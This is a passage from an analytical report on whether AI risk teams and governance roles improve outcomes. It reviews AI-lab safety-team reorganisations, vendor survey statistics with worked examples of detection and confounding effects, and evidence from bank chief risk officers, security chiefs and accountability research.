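OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. OpenAI then moved the remaining members into other research groups, saying this would integrate the work more deeply with the rest of its research. Leike, however, wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. In February 2026 it disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, calling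 the change a routine reorganisation.

OpenAI's Preparedness work has changed leaders several times. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the Safety Advisory Group had been under new leadership for two months when the company published its current framework in April 2025. The framework did not name the group's members. OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025 and hired one from Anthropic in February 2026. An outsider can read these changes as neglect followed by repair, or as normal turnover at a company that kept the function going.

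A risk control can continue after a firm disbands the team that ran it. If the retailer broke up its team of adversarial testers, the control would survive if product engineers ran the same tests before every release and a failed test still blocked the launch. Moving specialists into product teams can help, since interviewees in earlier studies had better experiences when they joined during design. But the specialists would report to managers with launch dates to meet, and the firm might gradually stop giving them time for the tests.

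The three companies probably lost different things. Microsoft kept the people who write rules and lost some of those who turned the rules into product decisions. Meta kept most of its specialists but moved them closer to the products they might need to criticise. At OpenAI, the main question is how much research never happened. The company still produced written plans after the Superalignment team ended. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework it published 11 months later highest on controls against loss of human control over AI, but still gave it only 30%. That score doesn't measure what the team would have achieved with the computing power it was promised.

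Meta has also changed who carries out reviews. Internal documents reported by NPR in May 2025 showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments for new features on apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new or complex problems. That October, the company cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that the more automated process needed fewer people.

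Automating reviews could be an improvement if reviewers had been approving routine changes without reading them, but the system may label risky features as low-risk. Suppose a company launches 1,000 features a year and automates 900 of the reviews. If the questionnaire wrongly labels 2% of those 900 features as low-risk, 18 risky features launch without human review. A feature's product team, which wants it launched, also fills in the questionnaire used to assess its risk. Auditing a random sample of the automated approvals would show how often risky features are mislabeled.

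### How practice differs from the documents

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and their actual practice may be better or worse. They cite xAI as an example of worse practice, because it had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A company can also satisfy a criterion with a bad control. It could set a precise but far too high threshold for dangerous capabilities, or hire an outside auditor who doesn't understand the subject.

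Outsiders can check some promises from publication dates alone. For example, Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, which roughly fits its timetable. The August report, *Risk Report* (2026), also includes sections on Anthropic's governance changes and on how it reviews models before using them internally. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out whether a report ever changed a decision.

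The best evidence so far of how these frameworks work in practice comes from Anthropic's own account of its lapses. After the first year of its policy, the company reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run others without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses created minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because, it said, the shorter deadline led to rushed tests. This may well have been right, but because Anthropic changed a deadline it had missed, someone independent needs to confirm that the deadline was the problem.

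Practice can also be stricter than the written policy. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks best, so readers could not have predicted from it when a pause would come. The company has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees' (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The July policy did not mention them. Both measures are voluntary, so the company could drop them without breaking the policy.

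Embedded evaluators might eventually supply the evidence that frameworks lack, if they can publish what they see. The most useful facts would be how many launches the Responsible Scaling Officer or the Safety Advisory Group delayed, how many of their objections the chief executive overruled, and what happened to the safeguards they requested. OpenAI already promises to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so it could publish a yearly count without revealing anything about its models.

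## Statistical studies: do firms with AI governance functions have better outcomes?

Several published statistics appear to compare firms that have AI risk teams with firms that don't, and in most of them, firms with AI governance do better. But nearly all come from IBM and other companies that sell governance software, training or advice. They also tend to group firms by their policies or controls rather than by who is in charge, so even a sound comparison of this kind would show only that controls help, not whether appointing someone gets them built.

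### Why a safer firm can report more incidents

A firm can report only the incidents it notices. Suppose a firm without a risk team has 100 harmful AI events in a year and notices 20 of them, while a similar firm with a team has 60 and notices 48:

| | Harmful events | Share noticed | Incidents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm without a risk team | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Firm with a risk team | 60 | 80% | 48 |

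The firm with the team suffers 40% fewer harmful events but reports 2.4 times as many. This is the detection effect, the rise in recorded incidents that comes from starting to look for them. At these detection rates, the firm with the team would report fewer incidents than the other firm only if it had fewer than 25 harmful events. A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that risk teams cause incidents. A board could make the same mistake in a new team's first year, when the number of reported incidents jumps.

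Firms probably miss many AI incidents. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 20% of organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval, while 11% were unsure and 69% said they had had none. Only 37% of the organisations had an AI governance policy, and only a third of those regularly audited for unapproved AI, so many of the organisations that reported no incident had probably never looked for one.

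The retailer can also use the fake claims that test its reviewers to estimate how much fraud it misses. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50 fake claims, their detection rate is about 80%, so if they caught 48 real frauds, that implies about 60 in total. The retailer can also estimate the rate from a second list of incidents. If customer complaints reveal 30 harmful events and the reviewers had already noticed 24, that again suggests a detection rate of 80%. Both methods will overstate the rate if the events used to test the reviewers are easier to notice than the rest.

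### Two claims of fewer incidents

IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives in early 2026 and reports that organisations that embed control directly into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents, apparently compared with those that rely on manual governance.

The IBM Institute for Business Value scored each organisation's governance on seven features: ownership, access controls, activity monitoring, ways to override an agent, risk assessment before deployment, rollback procedures and a formal framework. It combined them using structural equation modelling, which treats several answers as signs of one underlying quality, here governance maturity. Because ownership is one of seven features, the score is weak evidence about dedicated roles. The 25% figure appears in the press release, without a calculation, but not in the full report.

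The missing calculation matters because IBM also found that organisations with embedded control deploy 16 times as many AI agents. Suppose an organisation with manual governance has 100 agents and 20 incidents a year. An organisation with embedded control would then have 1,600 agents, and "25% fewer" could mean either of two things:

| Meaning of "25% fewer" | Incidents a year | Incidents per 100 agents |
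|---|---|---|
| Fewer in total | 15 | 0.9 |
| Fewer per agent | 240 | 15 |

On the first reading, each agent causes 95% fewer incidents. On the second, the organisation with embedded control has 12 times as many incidents as the one with manual governance. A board would draw very different conclusions from the two readings, and IBM does not specify which it means.

IBM's definition of an incident is also a problem, because it covers only unintended or harmful occurrences that required human correction. A bad refund counts if one of the retailer's employees reverses it by hand, but not if the payment software reverses it automatically. Embedded control could therefore lower the count without preventing any mistakes. Better monitoring would raise the count through the detection effect, and nobody knows which influence is larger.

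The surveyed organisations had an average of 54 incidents in the previous year, which seems implausibly low. According to the IBM Institute for Business Value, these organisations expect to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than now, which implies about 1,200 today, and each agent makes hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day. At only 100 a day, 1,200 agents would make 44 million decisions a year, or about 800,000 for every incident. The executives surveyed probably know about only a small share of what goes wrong, since their IT departments often can't keep track of new deployments, although the agents may instead be extraordinarily reliable. The institute also warns readers not to treat the associations in its report as proof of cause.

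An even larger figure, 45% fewer incidents at firms with mature AI governance, comes from a much weaker source, Kumar's *AI Security Statistics 2026*, an undated page from a company that sells AI security certificates. Kumar credits the figure to McKinsey's State of AI report but gives no edition, sample size or definition of an incident. The page applies the figure to security incidents in its text but to AI-related incidents in a table. Kumar also gives $4.88 million as the average cost of an AI-related security incident, but that was IBM's 2024 average for all data breaches. Until its origin is confirmed, the 45% figure deserves no weight.

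### Missing access controls

For IBM's 2025 annual breach study, the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. About 78 of them (13%) reported a breach involving their AI models or applications. IBM found that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who can use an AI system and what the system can access.

That means little unless we know how many other firms also lacked the control. The same is true of the finding that 32 out of 40 frauds happened at firms without a payment cap.

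The next year's figures allow a rough comparison. IBM (2026) studied 602 breached organisations, and more than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the exact share as 21%. It adds that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, while 40% of the whole sample applied such controls. If these figures use the same definitions, they imply the following numbers:

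| | Breach involving AI | Other breach only | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI access controls | 10 | 231 | 4% |
| Did not report having them | 116 | 245 | 32% |

In IBM's data, AI breaches were nearly eight times as common among organisations without proper access controls. One reason to doubt that the controls explain all of this difference is hindsight. An organisation whose AI system has just leaked customer records is unlikely to describe its access controls as proper, whereas one with identical controls that has avoided a breach might.

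The other is that the study included only organisations that had a breach of some kind. Suppose AI access controls have no effect, and 20 of 1,000 firms with them and 20 of 1,000 firms without them suffer an AI breach. But the firms with controls are larger and attract more criminals, so another 180 of them suffer ordinary breaches, compared with 40 of the others. Among breached firms, AI would be involved in 10% of breaches at firms with controls (20 of 200) and 33% at firms without them (20 of 60). The controls would appear to cut the risk of an AI breach by more than two-thirds.

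I still expect access controls to help, because an attacker who can't reach an AI system will find it harder to misuse. But we can't tell from IBM's data how much they help.

The figures on governance policies are weaker still as evidence of a link with AI breaches. The share of breached organisations without a finished AI governance policy rose from 63% in 2025 to 68% in 2026, and the share with an AI breach also rose. But Emerging Europe points out that the share with no policy at all fell from 41% to 35%, while the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. Each study also used a different sample of organisations, and IBM published no comparable figure for organisations that had avoided a breach.

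### The cost of a breach

IBM also compared what breaches cost at organisations with and without various safeguards. The global average in the 2025 report was $4.44 million. These were the differences most relevant to governance:

| Factor | Difference in average cost | As a share of $4.44 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance technology | −$191,893 | 4.3% |
| AI governance policies | −$147,097 | 3.3% |
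| Appointed chief information security officer | −$113,840 | 2.6% |
| Board-level oversight | −$110,772 | 2.5% |

The report lists 21 factors associated with lower breach costs, including encryption and employee training. IBM measured each factor in isolation and doesn't suggest adding up the savings, which overlap. An organisation with a large security budget and careful managers will probably have most of the factors, so the saving attributed to each one includes some of the effect of the others. Adding up all 21 savings gives an absurd total of $3.77 million, which would reduce the cost of a breach to about $670,000.

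Comparisons of firms with and without AI governance can be confounded, meaning that something else affects both the governance and the outcome. For example, careful managers may write an AI policy and also keep good backups. If the backups make a breach cheaper, the policy will look effective in a simple comparison even if it had no effect. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as firm size and industry, but it is hard to measure how careful managers are.

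IBM's sample was not random, and IBM warns that margins of error cannot be calculated from it. The $147,097 difference for policies may therefore not be a real saving. The study also excluded very large breaches, which firms have the most reason to prevent. Journalists have sometimes misreported IBM's figures. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gave the 2026 global average cost of a breach as $6 million, which was IBM's average for malicious breaches in which the attackers used AI. IBM's global average was $4.99 million, so the error was about seven times the saving associated with a governance policy.

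A control can also reduce total harm while raising the average cost of a breach. Suppose a firm has nine breaches that cost $1 million each and one that costs $10 million, for an average of $1.9 million. If a new control prevents five of the small breaches, total losses fall from $19 million to $14 million, but the average rises to $2.8 million. A study of average costs would therefore make a useful control look harmful.

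### When the outcome comes first

Reverse causation is also possible, because a breach can lead a firm to adopt governance. In the 2025 study, 49% of organisations planned to increase security spending after their breach, and 26% of those planned to buy AI governance tools. That is about 13% of the whole sample, or 76 organisations. A later survey could show these organisations with new tools and a recent breach, and readers could wrongly conclude that the tools don't work.

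IBM thinks firms have started to act before an incident, but its figures are poor evidence of this because all the organisations surveyed had recently suffered a breach. In the original study, 64% said they would spend more on security after their breach. In a follow-up in May 2026, 85% said they would spend more after learning what the most advanced AI models could do to attack them. The two figures also cover different groups, since the 64% is for the full sample and the 85% is for only the 356 organisations that knew about the new models.

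Reverse causation can also make governance look more effective than it is. The IBM Institute for Business Value found that organisations with embedded control had 18% higher operating margins. Embedded control may save money, but it takes a lot of engineering to set up, which profitable firms can more easily afford.

### Financial returns

Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, with whom he co-founded the Return on AI Institute, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Estrada (2026), in *Why CFOs—not chief AI officers—are the secret*, reports that where the chief financial officer (CFO) was responsible for achieving value from AI, 76% of respondents said they had achieved a great deal of it, a substantially higher share than where other executives were responsible.

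Only 2% of respondents, about 20 people, had this arrangement, so the 76% is about 15 people. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The respondents also judged the value themselves.

Srinivasan argues that finance departments make the numbers more credible. At DBS Bank in Singapore, for example, finance chiefs in each unit check claims about the value of AI before the bank adds them up. This is good practice, but it makes the reported returns more believable, not necessarily larger. A firm may also put its finance chief in charge only after AI has begun to save enough money to show up in the accounts. Or the finance chief may favour projects with easily counted savings and leave out useful ones that are hard to measure.

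IBM has separately claimed that firms with a chief AI officer earn higher returns on AI. This could be consistent with the survey, because a firm could do better with a chief AI officer in charge of AI than with nobody, and better still with its finance chief. But the same objections apply to IBM's claim, since a firm that already earns a lot from AI has more reason to create a senior post for it.

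Neither claim shows that anyone has made AI safer. If the retailer removed the approval step from its refund agent, its return on AI would look better until somebody exploited the lack of approval.

### A panel study of annual reports

*When AI Disclosure Intensifies* (Bonelli, 2026) has a stronger design than the surveys because it follows the same firms over time. It covers 53 large US companies outside finance, most of them in information technology, from 2020 to 2024 (265 firm-years). Bonelli counted AI-related terms in each annual report, then counted phrases about problems such as weak internal controls, corrected accounts and regulatory investigations. Bonelli calls the second count governance-risk disclosure.

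The main model is

ln(1 + risk phrases) = 0.0148 × AI terms − 0.000060 × (AI terms)² + other factors

The other factors include a baseline for each firm and a baseline for each year, so the model compares a firm with itself in other years, after removing changes that affected all the firms.

The squared term is negative, so the number of risk phrases rises with the number of AI terms in a report up to about 122, then falls. At the peak, one plus the number of risk phrases is about 2.5 times what it would be with no AI terms. Bonelli suggests that firms may go through a difficult transition when they start using AI, then develop better routines for overseeing it. If this is right, an AI governance function would have the most to do during the transition.

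Only 7.5% of the observations lie beyond the peak, or about 20 firm-years, which could come from as few as four companies, so the evidence for the falling part of the curve is much weaker than for the rising part. The pattern still held when Bonelli removed Nvidia, the company that used the most AI terms, and when Bonelli used the previous year's AI terms to predict risk phrases. The second result makes it less likely that firms wrote more about AI because they were already in trouble.

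The count of AI terms is also very broad. When Bonelli counted only explicit terms such as "machine learning", no company used more than 33 in its 2024 report. So most of the terms in a report near the peak must be looser technology terms, some of which may have little to do with AI.

Above all, the study does not measure AI incidents, as Bonelli makes clear. The retailer's agent could pay out thousands of false refunds without adding any risk phrases to the annual report, and an accounting error unrelated to AI could add several. The detection effect applies here too, since a company with better auditors may find and disclose more weaknesses. The study also did not record which companies had an AI risk team. It tested whether the pattern changed when the chief executive also chaired the board, or when one of the four largest accounting firms was the auditor, and found no clear difference.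 Nearly all the companies used one of those four auditors, so the second test had little chance of detecting a difference.

For each outcome, these are the samples and comparisons behind the main figures:

| Outcome | Sample | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents (IBM) | 2,000 technology executives | Embedded control and, apparently, manual governance | 25% fewer; total or per agent not stated |
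| Breaches involving AI (calculated from Emerging Europe) | 602 breached organisations | With and without AI access controls | 4% and 32% |
| Cost of a breach (IBM) | 600 breached organisations | AI governance policies, measured against the average | $147,097 lower |
| Value from AI (Estrada) | 1,006 executives | Finance chief in charge and other executives in charge | 76% reported great value, substantially more than for others |
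| Governance-risk disclosure (Bonelli) | 53 US companies over five years | The same company in different years | Rises up to about 122 AI terms, then falls |

### A study that could settle the matter

A better study would follow firms before and after they made someone responsible for AI risk. In *Who Leads the AI Agenda?*, Das and Xiao (2026) plan to use data on US public companies from 2015 to 2024 to study whether chief AI officers make companies more innovative, but they have not yet reported results. Researchers could use similar data to study harm instead if they had a reliable record of incidents.

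The study needs to compare firms that made an appointment with firms that had an equally bad year and did not. Suppose the retailer usually suffers ten serious frauds a year but has 18 in one year through bad luck. The board appoints a head of AI risk, and the next year the number returns to ten. A before-and-after comparison would show a 44% fall in fraud, even if the new head had no effect.

Firms that appoint someone later can provide this comparison. Suppose one group appoints heads of AI risk in 2027 and a similar group does so in 2029. Until 2029, the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the appointments. For every million tasks that their AI agents complete, the two groups might have these numbers of harmful incidents:

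| | 2026 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed in 2027 | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Not yet appointed | 11 | 10 | −1 |

The estimated effect is three fewer incidents per million tasks (−4 − (−1) = −3). This method, called difference-in-differences, removes stable differences between the groups and changes that affected both equally, such as the release of a safer model. It assumes that both groups' incident rates would have changed by the same amount without the appointments, so researchers should check whether the rates moved together in the years before 2027. They should also stop using the second group for comparison once it makes its own appointments, because they would then be comparing established teams with new ones.

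Someone outside the firm has to record the incidents, because the appointment will change the firm's own ability to notice them. A payment processor could count refunds that went to accounts it later closed for fraud. Regulators could supply complaints, and researchers could pose as customers to test for discrimination. Outsiders will miss most incidents, but this matters less if they miss the same share before and after the appointment. If they notice 10% of harmful events, a fall from 100 to 60 will appear as a fall from 10 to 6, which is still 40%.

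Researchers would also have to record what each appointee could do. Grouping a head of AI risk who has a veto and a team of testers with an adviser who has neither could hide a real effect. They should date the role from when the appointee first had the power to stop a launch, which may be months after the press release. They should also record when each control passed its test. If incidents fell but firms built no more controls and built them no earlier, something other than the new role was probably responsible.

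The hardest part of such a study would be finding enough firms. Suppose 5% of firms have a serious AI incident each year and a dedicated role would halve that to 2.5%. Even a simple comparison would need about 900 firm-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Schmitt found only 70 US companies that had appointed an AI executive in ten years, so researchers would have to follow all 70 for about 13 years. They could get an answer sooner by combining data from several countries or by counting smaller, more common incidents.

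A single firm could also run an experiment. Suppose it has 60 AI applications and a new risk team that can work on only 20 in its first year. If it chose the 20 by lottery, it could compare them with the other 40 after that year. The lottery would prevent careful product managers from volunteering first and the firm from sending the team wherever something had just gone wrong. The firm would still need outside records or planted tests, since the team would notice more problems in the applications it worked on. The result would apply mainly to that firm, and it would understate the benefit if the team's advice spread to the other 40 applications. Controlled experiments are rare in research on responsible AI, but this one would take little extra work because the firm has to put the applications in some order anyway.

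## Comparable evidence: chief risk officers, security chiefs and other compliance roles

Banks have employed chief risk officers since the 1990s, and researchers have years of data on them and on people with similar duties in other fields. Nobody has yet run a comparable study of AI risk roles, but people in those roles also have to restrain colleagues who gain from taking risks, often without being able to give them orders.

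### Banks with stronger risk functions

A trader can earn steady profits for years from a position that will lose heavily in a crash, and may collect several bonuses before the crash comes. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tested whether a strong risk department limits such losses. They studied 72 US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007.

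Each bank received a yearly score based on six facts. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

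The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year, or about 12 days. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% lower in a comparison across banks and 13.2% lower in a comparison of each bank with itself. Tail risk averaged 4.7%, so these reductions would bring it down to about 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

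A bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and strengthen its risk department at the same time, so the stronger department may not be what reduced the risks. To separate the two, Ellul and Yerramilli used an industry-wide rise in scores between 1998 and 2000. They predicted each bank's later score from the rise at other banks of similar size, which the bank's own caution should not have affected. Higher predicted scores were still linked to lower tail risk. This is good evidence, but banks of similar size also face similar markets and supervisors, so their peers' scores could reflect other changes that made them all safer.

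It is harder to tell which part of a strong risk function a firm should copy. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the chief risk officer's standing separately from the quality of the board's oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither was significantly linked to tail risk.

They also tested whether banks strengthen their risk functions after heavy losses. US banks that lost heavily in Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk functions than other banks in later years, and had not improved more than the others. The industry as a whole improved after 1998, partly because of a change in banking law. So an incident may prompt a whole industry to act without prompting the firms it hurt most to do more than the rest, perhaps because those firms still want to take the same risks.

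### Whom the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at whether the chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive at 85 US banks. The banks' shares lost an average of 26% between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjustment for differences such as size and capital, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns 24 percentage points higher than other banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 points lower.

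Those differences are huge, but the first group had only seven banks and the second had six, so one or two banks could change the result. The records also look incomplete. The risk officer sat on the executive board at 31 of the banks, yet at least 20 of these officers apparently reported to neither the board nor the chief executive. Most of them presumably did report to one or the other, but their banks' annual reports didn't mention it.

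A seat on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. Firms with a board risk committee had returns 31 points lower, but returns were almost five points higher for each meeting the committee held in a year. These estimates imply that a committee had to meet about seven times a year before returns were higher than without one, though they are too rough to establish an exact threshold. They fit the idea that a committee that rarely meets is there for appearance.

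Returns during a crash also don't measure how a bank performs in better years. A bank that avoided risky mortgages would have earned less in the boom, and Aebi and colleagues accept that a stronger risk officer may reduce profits in normal years. Sabato worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so he had some stake in the paper's advice that risk officers should rank alongside chief executives.

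### Risk officers who encouraged risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin's *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) covered the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto's summary, it found that banks with a chief risk officer made more use of the riskiest derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency. The risky kinds were swaps, credit derivatives and privately traded options, which a bank may be unable to sell in a crisis. The study found no such link for futures and forwards, which are older and safer. If banks had appointed risk officers simply because all their derivatives business was growing, use of both kinds should have increased.

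The university's best-known example is weaker than it looks. The university reports that JPMorgan's credit derivatives covered $366 million of assets in 2002, when the bank promoted a chief risk officer, and more than $8 billion in 2008. Both figures seem to be a thousand times too small, because US regulators recorded about $8 trillion for the bank in 2008. Correcting both would still show more than twentyfold growth, but the whole market for these contracts was growing extremely fast.

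Pernell and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that risk officers had taken on a new aim, increasing profits. Risk managers lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, so they began to promise that they could maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that they came to believe a bank's margin for error did not serve shareholders. Mikes, in *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, describes a similar tension between regulators, who wanted compliance, and governance guidelines that encouraged risk managers to become "business partners".

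This is unusual for a compliance job. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a summary of a talk by Dobbin, notes that such specialists more often exaggerate the danger of government penalties, which makes their work seem more important. An AI risk officer could overstate risks or understate them. At the retailer, one officer might demand a human check on every $5 refund, while another might raise the payment cap from $500 to $5,000 because the fraud model predicts few losses. The second officer would look better until someone found a kind of attack that was not in the model's training data.

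The other explanation is organisational licensing. Psychologists have found that people sometimes behave worse after doing something that makes them feel virtuous. Pernell and colleagues suggest that a bank's managers similarly became less careful about risk once someone else was officially in charge of it.

A simple example shows how much harm this could do. Suppose a product team finds 60 of the 100 flaws in its AI agents, and the other 40 reach customers. The firm then hires a risk team that catches half of what the product team misses:

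| Flaws the product team finds | Flaws the risk team finds | Flaws that reach customers |
|---|---|---|
| 60, as before | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 35 | 35 |
| 10 | 45 | 45 |

In the last row, the firm is worse off than it was without a risk team, even though the team can truthfully report finding 45 flaws. The product managers in earlier interviews who trusted that colleagues had already approved a product may have been relaxing in this way.

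Neither explanation is certain. A bank that had already decided to expand into complex derivatives might have appointed a risk officer first. Many Canadian banks also appointed risk officers before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives, and Pernell does not yet know why.

Holding more derivatives may not mean that a bank's risk officer failed. Stulz (2014), in *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks*, argues that a well-governed bank takes the amount of risk that is best for its shareholders, within the law. A good risk officer might therefore approve more risk, which may be too much for the taxpayers and customers who pay for part of a bank's collapse.

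### A law that forced banks to appoint risk officers

The best test of whether an appointment itself reduces risk comes from a legal requirement, because a bank that has to appoint someone isn't choosing to do so out of caution. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, US regulators required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used difference-in-differences to compare banks that had to make a change with banks that already complied.

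The study compared 14 banks with 38 others and found that risk committees had no significant effect on the volatility of the banks' shares. It also found no jump in risk at the $10 billion threshold, where banks just below should resemble those just above. Where the law forced banks to appoint a chief risk officer, however, volatility ended up about 23% higher than expected.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that the new officers made their banks riskier. Only four banks had to appoint one. The comparison banks had also become riskier during the financial crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect of the appointments was no longer significant.

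| Study | Banks | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 | Strength of the risk function | One standard deviation stronger: tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower |
| Aebi and colleagues | 85 | Risk officer's reporting line | Crisis returns 24 points higher if to the board, 28 points lower if to the chief executive |
| Pernell and colleagues | 157 | Whether the bank had a risk officer | More use of the riskiest derivatives |
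| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 23 | Whether the law forced an appointment | Volatility 23% higher, but not significant without 2008 and 2009 |

These results conflict less than they seem. The last two studies measured whether a bank had a risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how important the officer was. They defined the job broadly enough to include some chief credit and compliance officers, and by 2008 every bank in their sample had someone who fit the definition. One bank could therefore comply with a rule by giving an existing employee the title, while another that listed the same title on its website had a risk officer among its best-paid executives.

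Traders in JPMorgan's London investment office lost $6 billion in 2012 even though the bank had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* (2012).

### Security chiefs and the breaches nobody notices

There is less direct evidence on chief information security officers. Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013) found that companies with an IT executive in top management were less likely to have a reported security breach. That executive is often the chief information officer, who has priorities besides security, so the result is only indirect evidence about security chiefs.

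Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and Young (2016) found the reverse for board committees on technology. Companies with such a committee were more likely to report a breach, but the difference faded as the committee became established. The detection effect could explain this pattern, or companies may create committees when they expect to be attacked. Neither study shows what would happen if a firm promoted its security chief.

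Counting known breaches can make a firm's security look successful when an attack has simply gone undetected, as happened at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. According to a 2018 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, Equifax told its staff in March 2017 to repair a known software flaw within 48 hours, but nobody repaired it in one system that handled customers' complaints. Attackers got in that May and stayed for 76 days. A device that should have inspected the traffic had been unable to do so for 19 months because its security certificate had expired, and staff saw the attack almost as soon as they renewed the certificate.

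Equifax's chief security officer at the time reported to the company's top lawyer, while the staff who ran its computer systems reported to a different executive. The committee blamed this arrangement for a gap between the company's security policies and what its IT staff did. In the terms used for AI controls, the security chief could order a repair but did not control the people who had to make it.

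### Responsibility compared with training

Diversity programmes provide one of the few large comparisons between giving someone responsibility and training everyone. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used federal data on 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Some employers had made a committee or full-time staff responsible for diversity, while others had tried to reduce managers' biases through training or to help women and minority employees through mentoring and networks.

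Assigning responsibility for diversity worked best. After an employer created a diversity committee, the odds that white women, black women and black men held management jobs rose by roughly 10% to 30%, depending on the group. These gains were modest, since a 20% rise in the odds would increase a group's share of management jobs from 5% to about 5.9%. Training did little on its own but worked better at workplaces where someone was also responsible for results, probably because that person could check whether managers applied it.

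This study avoids the detection effect, because employers count the managers on their payroll in much the same way whether or not they have a diversity committee. Its weakness is that an employer may create a committee when its leaders start to care about diversity, and their interest could produce some of the gains. Federal contractors also had outside pressure to act. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020) describes how they might have to assign responsibility, set goals and timetables, and create internal reporting and auditing systems, so a firm that copies only the appointment may get a smaller benefit.

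### Making people answer for their decisions

In laboratory experiments, researchers can remove these differences between employers by randomly assigning who has to explain a decision. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that accountability often fails to improve judgement. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know and who is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. When people know the audience's views, they tend to express similar ones.

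In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants read the evidence in a murder case. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this mistake, but those who found out only afterwards did not.

This suggests that the retailer's product managers have a reason to look for problems if they know during design that an independent tester will ask how they chose the refund limit, but a reason to defend the limit they already chose if they first hear about the review in launch week. Rewarding them only for results may also backfire, because people judged on results sometimes stick with a failing decision in the hope of proving it right. However, this evidence comes mostly from short experiments on students, who had no bonuses or careers at stake.

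Since March 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators later extended the regime to insurers and most other financial firms.

In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms that answered its survey said the regime had improved behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. The regime also began for every bank on the same day, alongside other reforms, so its effect can't be isolated by comparing similar banks with and without it.

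The British bank TSB's failed move to a new computer system in 2018 is especially relevant to firms that rent AI models. The failure locked many customers out of their accounts, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready. Under such a regime, the retailer's responsible executive could not simply rely on a model developer's assurance that its agent resists fraud. However, Abarca's fine came five years after the failure, and many executives will have moved on by then.

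### Conditions for an effective role

Four conditions recur in this research, but the strength of the evidence for them varies widely. Independence from the people who profit from the risks has the best support, though much of that evidence comes from a role that lacked independence. The risk officers Pernell and colleagues describe held senior posts, but they defined success much as the traders did. Reporting to the board would not change that, though a fixed salary, in line with multitask theory, might help.

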